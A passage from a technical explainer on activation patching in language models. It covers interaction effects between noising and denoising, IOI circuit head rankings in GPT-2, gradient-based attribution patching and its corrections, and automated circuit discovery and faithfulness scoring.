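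| INT | −1 | 1 |

Noising one switch does not reveal its effect on the OR lamp, and denoising one switch does not reveal its effect on the AND lamp. For these lamps, INT has the opposite sign to the interaction in the earlier table, because that interaction was the effect of removing both switches minus the effects of removing each one.

In GPT-2 small, L9H9 is a Name Mover with an interaction like that of the OR lamp. On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a PIE of 2.575 and an INT of −2.281, so the NIE is only 0.294. Putting the head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only about a ninth as much. The head therefore ranks first of 144 by denoising but twelfth by noising. Self-repair can hide the whole group's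 effect in the same way. When *MURANO* mean-ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520.

### The route around every component

Interactions arise because the residual stream always carries other information past the patched component. When a head adds its output, the stream also contains the outputs of all earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Patching changes the head's contribution, $h$, but leaves the rest, $r$, unchanged. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the sum $r+h$, so the effect of changing $h$ depends on $r$, as in Hewitt's argument.

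Suppose the output is the square of the number in the stream. The component contributes 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt, while the rest of the stream contributes 0 and 2. The output is then 0 in the corrupted run, 1 if only the component takes its clean value, 4 if only the rest does, and 9 in the clean run. Denoising therefore gives 1 and noising gives 9 − 4 = 5, so INT is 4. If the output were simply the number in the stream, both methods would give 1.

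Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a general version of this. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, then

$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the states between the four runs. In the example, the second derivative of a square is 2, so INT is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The interaction is zero if the component's output is the same for both prompts, if nothing that bypasses the component changes, or if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when the later layers act linearly over this range.

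This last condition often holds in Tracr models, which are small transformers compiled from a written program instead of trained. Tracr stores each of the program's variables in its own part of the stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. Researchers often use such models to benchmark circuit-finding methods, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained model, where interactions are common.

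### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and by PIE to see how much the choice of direction matters. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt only changes one word between singular and plural. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 on IOI, where the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names.

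These two results differ in model, task and prompts, so they don't show which difference matters. IOI in GPT-2 small allows a more controlled comparison. The correlation there was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. The more similar prompts gave more similar rankings, as the formula predicts, because they make $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ smaller. On the same task with unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a rank correlation gives the many heads with little effect as much weight as the few with large effects.

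But the heads in the IOI circuit include some with large effects that only one method detects:

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
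| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising underrates heads whose contribution adds little once the rest of the model has clean input. For example, the four Backup Name Movers that most resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. L9H6 even appears harmful, since corrupting its output improves the clean run. But *MURANO*, which patched heads only at the final position, found that L9H6 was one of the three heads whose corruption did the most damage. The sign of a noising effect can therefore depend on the experimental setup.

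Denoising misses heads that work only in combination with others. In a corrupted run with three different names, restoring a Previous Token, Duplicate Token or Induction head has almost no effect, because the other heads still have no repeated name to process. The top 26 heads by PIE include only one of the nine heads in these groups, while the top 26 by NIE include all nine.

Using more similar prompts would make the rankings agree, but the experiment could then miss the Induction heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and all four Induction heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. A small interaction may therefore mean that the experiment has not tested the mechanism, rather than that the heads act independently.

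### Interactions between groups

Researchers usually go on to remove many components at once, which brings in further interactions among the components they remove. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising a set $C$ is

$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M)+\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq C\\|T|\ge 2}}\mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

$Y(C)$ is now the output of the clean run with every component in $C$ corrupted, and $Y(\varnothing)$ is the output with none corrupted. Each subset of at least two components has its own cross-interaction, xINT, so a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them. For a pair, xINT is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects, so it is positive for the OR lamp and negative for the AND lamp.

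Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompts. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in this way lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while the effects they report for ablating each of these heads separately add up to 5.66. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. It also lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit did on 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs.

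The other 118 heads explain how removing more can do less damage. Ablating them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44. If the two groups acted independently, ablating all the heads would therefore cost 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. It actually costs 3.68, and the shortfall is the cross-interaction:

$$3.68-4.75-1.44\approx-2.52$$

The unrounded figures give an interaction of −2.52. Because of this interaction, ablating the 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. If the prompts resembled those of Wang and colleagues, for which the average logit difference was 3.56, the model would have almost no preference between the names with every head ablated, and would prefer the wrong name by about 1.2 with only the circuit ablated.

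The 1.44 is one measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model, so a standard test of circuits includes interactions of this kind. Feed-forward layers interact too. In the earlier task about the year a war ended, ablating layer 1's feed-forward layer reduced GPT-2 small's preference for a later year by 0.374, and ablating layer 2's reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate reductions.

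### INT as a diagnostic

Neither direction of patching gives a complete ranking, and averaging the two would hide why they disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT as a diagnostic. A large value indicates that a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, and that choosing components one at a time by NIE may miss part of the mechanism. A researcher who has both noised and denoised a component already has the four outputs needed to calculate INT.

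The sign of a component's INT gives a clue to its role. In the IOI circuit, Name Movers and most of their backups have a negative INT. Induction and Previous Token heads have a positive INT and a PIE near zero, while Negative Name Movers have a positive INT and a negative PIE. But INT does not show which components a head interacts with. Three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present, while the NIE of L10H2, whose INT is only −0.07, rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating groups. In an unfamiliar circuit, researchers can use INT to choose which groups to test, but they still need to run the tests.

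A single signed number also cannot show that a component duplicates some parts of a model and depends on others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses three numbers, based on how much a component improves the prediction when it is added to each combination of the others. Uniqueness is the smallest gain. Redundancy is the gain when the component acts alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain when it acts alone. If we measure gains in the lamps' output instead, a switch in the OR lamp has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy, while a switch in the AND lamp has a synergy of 1 and no redundancy.

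Aghilar and colleagues tested all combinations of ten units in the IOI circuit and found that L9H6 had negative uniqueness. It made the prediction worse in at least one context and better in others, which agrees with its positive PIE and negative NIE. Testing units only in pairs can miss such dependence. For example, a lamp that lights when an odd number of its three switches are on depends on all three. But if any one switch is set at random, the lamp is lit half the time whatever the other two do, so no pair shows any interaction.

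### Patching part of an activation

A component's activation usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers often want to patch only one direction within it. If $\mathbf v$ is a direction of length 1, they replace the activation $\mathbf h$ with

$$\mathbf h+\big[(\mathbf h_{\text{source}}-\mathbf h)\cdot\mathbf v\big]\,\mathbf v$$

where $\mathbf h_{\text{source}}$ is the activation on the other prompt. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $\mathbf v$ by training it until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

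*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can succeed by switching on a pathway that the model does not normally use. Its example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden units with values $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

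Suppose the input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(1,0,5)$, and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units instead gives $(3,2,1)$, and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally zero. Both patches give the same output, so the output alone doesn't show which direction the network uses.

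Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference between the names. Patching all the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward layer gave −8%, a slight increase in the logit difference, but patching one learned direction within them gave 46.7%. That layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in these dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction they learned in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

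In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer, would fail the same test. Some combinations of the second and third units cancel out in the output. Removing the part of the third unit that lies along these combinations leaves a direction that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the original effect. So a large fall in the effect does not prove that a direction is spurious. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the directions. They argue that such a rotation in the real cases would require mixing activations from different components.

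Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the learned direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. They note that a fall in the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the logit difference. The warning about percentages is fair, but the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so 46.7% represents a fall of roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues answer the general objection by noting that several components often contribute to one signal, and three with effects of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a separate experiment on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This training may simply have produced a direction that returns the other fact's answer.

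A more recent paper offers a check that does not depend on what counts as an illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that if the activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. In the toy network, which is linear, the sum is exact:

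| Direction patched | Change in hidden units | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (0, 0, 4) | 4 |
| First plus second | (2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| First minus second | (2, −2, 0) | −4 |
| Whole activation | (4, 0, 4) | 4 |

Patching the misleading direction has an effect because the patch leaves out the opposing direction that normally cancels it. By the same reasoning, if patching one direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer gives 46.7% and patching the whole layer gives −8%, the rest of the layer must contribute about −55 percentage points, to a first approximation.

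Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the usual training objective favours such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. In a small Qwen2.5 model classifying a film review, a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models when DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than to maximise the probability of the new answer. A learned direction with a larger effect therefore doesn't necessarily give a better account of where the model stores a concept.

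### States the model never reaches

Like ablation, patching of any kind can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce, and this applies to two of the four outputs that define INT. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Taking one neuron's value from the point $(1,0)$ and the other's from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt2$ from the centre. They prove that for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the neurons, some combination of natural values will fall outside the shape. They also measured the activations produced by three common methods, including a version of DAS, and found that all three differed from natural activations by more than natural ones differed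 from each other.

A patch can give a valid result even when it pushes activations outside their natural range. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, all natural activations have the form $(x,0,x)$, so patching the third unit to get $(1,0,5)$ produces an unnatural state. But the mismatch is in the first unit, which does not affect the output. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless for claims about the overall computation. A divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive.

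They built a small network with three hidden units to illustrate this. Inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit, and inputs of class B activate none. The network answers "A" if any unit is active. A common way to test whether a direction represents the class is to add the average difference between the two classes to a class B input. For one of the two class B inputs, this changes the answer to "A", but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates. The network therefore gives the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't use on natural inputs, even though the experiment appears to confirm that the direction represents the class. The change may also have effects that only appear in other contexts, and no test can cover every context.

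As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty on large differences between each patched activation and the average natural activation for inputs that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model based on Llama, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases, and the learned directions also worked better on new classes. But a smaller distance does not guarantee that the patch avoids hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones. A divergent patch that reliably changes the answer may be good enough for controlling a model, but it is weaker evidence of how the model normally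 reaches that answer.

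## Gradient shortcuts for activation patching

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component on every pair of prompts. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But if each neuron at each token position counts as a component, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient calculation. The estimates can be far off, and even exact ones would include interactions between components, because the patching effects themselves do.

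### One gradient for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the model's response with a straight line. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run to be patched, $a+\delta$ its value on the other prompt, and $M$ the output, such as the logit difference. Patching measures

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

and attribution patching estimates it as

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

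Running the model once on each of the two prompts gives $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $\nabla M$ for all of them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) uses the same three passes to score every connection between components, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

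The linear estimate is inaccurate where the response curves. Suppose that $M(a)=a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 0. The true change is −1. The gradient at 1 is 2 and $\delta$ is −1, so the estimate is −2. The next term of the Taylor series, half the second derivative times $\delta^2$, is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, and adding it gives the correct −1. If the patch instead moves $a$ from 0 to 1, the gradient at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0, although the true change is 1.

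Even so, the method can work well as a filter. Kramár and colleagues used the estimates to decide which components to test first in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and found the most influential ones in fewer runs than with any alternative they tried. This was true even when the two prompts were unrelated passages. But the estimates can also be nearly useless. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.089 between estimated and exact effects in one robot-control model. For one type of altered instruction, the estimate was large and positive while the exact effect was negative.

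### AtP\*

A researcher who measures the top-ranked components exactly will find any whose estimates were too high. But an influential component with an estimate near zero ranks too low to be measured, so the researcher misses it. Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* to prevent such misses.

Some misses come from saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to only two positions and scores one 10 higher than the other, giving it an attention weight of 0.99995. If patching the query reverses the two scores, the weight falls to 0.00005. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs.

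Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that causes the cancellation gives the component a large estimate, which raises its average.

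Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they could have missed. This check assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up, so strong interactions between components would make the limit unreliable.

### Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path instead of taking it at one end. In the example, the gradient falls evenly from 2 to 0, so its average is 1 and the estimate is exactly −1. With enough steps, this recovers the exact effect of patching any single component, but each component needs its own path. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching every head exactly would take 1,024 ordinary runs.

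EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, saves compute by sharing one path among all components. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the score of component $c$ as

$$\hat e_c=\big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z'+\frac km(z-z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

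where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are their embeddings, and $L$ is the output measure. The average also allows researchers to score components by how far the model's whole output distribution moves from its original one. That distance is zero in the clean run and cannot go lower, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP would give every component a score of zero.

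How much the averaging helps depends on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked components using each kind of gradient, then measured how well the top-ranked components preserved the model's performance. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, single gradients scored between 1.10 and 1.26, and integrated gradients between 1.10 and 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, single gradients scored 0.14 on all four, and integrated gradients between 0.91 and 1.20.

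### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It holds attention weights and the normalisation's $\sigma$ constant and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities. At an activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

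On 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the names swapped, the estimates for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects under attribution patching and 0.956 under RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. But estimates can correlate highly with the exact effects and still be the wrong size, and RelP's rules are not a better approximation in general. For example, treating $a^2$ as the product $a\times a$ and halving its gradient gives the correct change of −1 when $a$ moves from 1 to 0. When $a$ moves from 1 to 2, the true change is 3, and halving gives 1, which is further off than the ordinary gradient's estimate of 2.

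### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They wrote it as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. $H$ depends on everything between the component and the output.

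Zhang and Wang compared this curvature with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Across three models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected. So a fix that corrects only the step where a component acts, such as AtP\*'s correction for the softmax, can remove only part of the error.

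To show which estimates need correcting, they define a reliability score:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A low score is good. In the example of $a^2$, the score is 1/2 for the move from 1 to 0, which matches the relative error, since the estimate of 2 is off by 1. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

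The correction adds $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate. Forming all of $H$ would take far too much compute, but a second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ directly. On Pythia-410M, the corrected calculation took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into $K$ steps and correct each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

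They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
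| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction's largest reduction in error was 82%, on IOI with five steps. On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts the correction hardly helped, and curvature may not be the only reason. Integrated gradients with a separate path for each head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on IOI with Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Some of the measured error seems to come from something other than curvature, so handling curvature better would not remove it.

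The correction improved the rankings that researchers use to choose circuits. In GPT-2 small, L4H11, one of the Previous Token heads in the IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, which would have excluded it from a circuit of 26 heads. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. It also raised agreement with exact patching on the top 20 heads from 95% to 100%. On a task where the model must give a war an end year later than its start year, the five-step correction raised agreement on the top five heads from 70% to 83%.

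### Learning from a few exact measurements

Patching a few components exactly can also correct the estimates for the others, if the errors follow a pattern. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many components' errors have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample exactly and adds the median error to all the unmeasured estimates. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

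With exact measurements of 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with a method that spent the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this reduced the error in their estimated average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%, but in one of these models it increased the error in the IOI averages by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to measuring heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, so the errors the method learned from were not typical.

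### A perfect approximation still leaves out interactions

All these repairs aim at the effect of patching one component, which depends on the state of the others. The two lamps show what happens when the approximation is perfect. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off, the AND lamp is $ab$ and the OR lamp is $a+b-ab$. Both switches start on:

| Change in the light | OR | AND |
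|---|---|---|
| Turning off one switch, exact | 0 | −1 |
| Turning off one switch, attribution patching | 0 | −1 |
| EAP-IG score for one switch | −½ | −½ |
| Turning off both switches, exact | −1 | −1 |

Attribution patching gives the exact effect of each single switch here, and these effects do not add up to the joint effect. EAP-IG moves both switches together, so its scores add up to the joint effect but do not give the effect of either switch alone. As Zhang and Wang put it, such scores mix in the interactions between components.

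The second-order correction can also mix in interactions between components. Zhang and Wang describe saving compute by calculating $H\delta$ for all components at once and reading off each component's part. The correction for component $i$ then includes terms of the form $\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j$, which link it to every other component $j$. In the lamp example, these terms would change the correct single-switch estimates to −½ as well. In their tests, the corrected scores were still usually closer to the exact effects of single heads.

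The choice between noising and denoising also matters for gradient estimates. Denoising L4H11 has almost no effect, so even a perfect gradient estimate of the denoising effect would miss this head.

A method that accurately estimates the effects of single components may not find the best circuit. GIM did well on a benchmark for finding circuits, but it estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of Zhang and Wang's 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat EAP-IG in five of six settings on the same benchmark, but on IOI in Gemma-2-2B it scored 2.15 to EAP-IG's 3.29.

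### Variation across prompts and settings

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts, and the average can depend heavily on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used exact activation patching on every connection in GPT-2 small and found that a score's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So the effects themselves vary across prompts, and the gradient approximation adds more variation.

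They then used EAP-IG to select circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they drew new sets of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. It was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, although this average leaves out the subject-verb agreement task.

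Changing the settings of EAP-IG could produce circuits with few connections in common. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version selected 28 connections. Méloux and colleagues also ran a version that took the median score across prompts instead of the sum, and patched in activations from the corrupted prompt instead of average activations. It selected 10 connections, only three of which were among the 28. Both circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. Two IOI circuits shared one connection, but the circuits for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is less surprising.

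Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts.

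## Finding circuits and testing whether they reproduce the model

After scoring single components or connections, a researcher still has to choose which ones to keep as the circuit, and then check whether they reproduce the model's behaviour when everything else is corrupted. Both steps change many parts at once, so interactions that the individual scores leave out can affect either one.

### The model as a graph

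Methods for finding circuits treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward layers, plus the input embedding and the final logits, so GPT-2 small has 158 nodes. Components communicate through the residual stream, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts a head's query, key and value as separate inputs, which gives roughly 32,000 edges. A single head in the last layer has 432 incoming edges, because each of its three inputs receives the outputs of 144 earlier nodes.

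Researchers remove an edge by replacing what one component passes to one later input with the value that component produces on the corrupted prompt. Other later inputs still receive the component's output from the current run. To test a circuit, researchers run the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit removed in this way.

Researchers choose how detailed a circuit is. Wang and colleagues tied each head in the IOI circuit to particular token positions, and their circuit of 26 heads includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Automated methods usually keep or remove each edge at all positions together, even if the edge matters mainly at one. On a task with repeated sequences, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 64% to 74% of the attribution fell on the position where the model makes its prediction.

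### Pruning edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search that earlier researchers had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph $G$ and works back from the output to the input:

1. Take an edge that enters the current node and remove it temporarily from the remaining graph $H$, which gives $H_{\text{new}}$.
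2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from those of the full model, using the KL divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise put it back.

The condition in the last step is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

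ACDC limits the damage from each removal rather than optimising the circuit as a whole, so small losses can add up. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.9$\tau$ raise it by 900$\tau$ in total. But because ACDC tests each edge in the graph that remains after earlier removals, it takes some interactions into account. In the OR lamp, removing the first switch leaves the light on, so ACDC drops that switch. Removing the second would then put out the light, so ACDC keeps it. A ranking based on removing each switch alone would give both a score of zero. Which switch survives depends only on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

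ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges for the task of giving a war an end year later than its start year, and earlier manual work had found all 68. It was less reliable on two small Tracr models with known circuits. It recovered those circuits perfectly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when they used activations from corrupted prompts instead.

### Selecting by score

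A much faster method scores every edge once, for instance with EAP-IG, averages the scores over prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Researchers often take the smallest set that recovers about 80% of the model's performance. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *Who Wins the Conflict?* to two models that process both speech and text, and had to keep 20% of the components in one and 10% in the other.

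The result depends on whether the researcher ranks edges by signed score, which favours those that support the right answer, or by absolute value, which also selects those that oppose it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues. They discarded edges whose scores changed sign when they resampled the prompts, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most positive edges, and filled the rest by absolute value.

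### Learning a mask

A third approach trains the selection directly. Each edge $e$ gets a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and passes on a mixture of its clean and corrupted values in that proportion. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{masked model})+\lambda\sum_e m_e$$

The first term keeps the predictions close to the model's, and the second penalises large circuits. After training, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1. Because training adjusts the numbers together, the mask can reflect the edges' joint effects, but keeping a redundant edge still adds to the penalty. For the OR lamp, the penalty pushes training towards keeping only one switch.

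Each value of $\lambda$ produces one circuit, so finding a smaller or larger one means training again. MAttr, the method in *Matryoshka attribution*, avoids this by drawing a random circuit size $k$ at every training step. It learns a score $s_i$ for each component or edge and sets its mask to $\sigma(s_i+c_k)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks sum to $k$. One run therefore ranks all the components or edges, and researchers can use the ranking to select a circuit of any size. In its benchmark tests, MAttr learned to maximize the logit difference rather than match the model's.

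Khadka trained one system to prune circuits for many tasks. During training on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, the system was rewarded for removing edges and penalised if performance fell below a target. After a little extra training on each of seven new behaviours, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges. It started from only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest, so it could not recover any edge ranked lower. A separate search for each behaviour found smaller circuits with less compute.

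### The circuit faithfulness score

The usual test asks how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers. If $m$ is the average logit difference, the circuit faithfulness score is

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 in the clean run, −0.4 when everything is corrupted, and 3.0 when only the circuit stays clean. The score is then (3.0 + 0.4) / (3.6 + 0.4) = 0.85.

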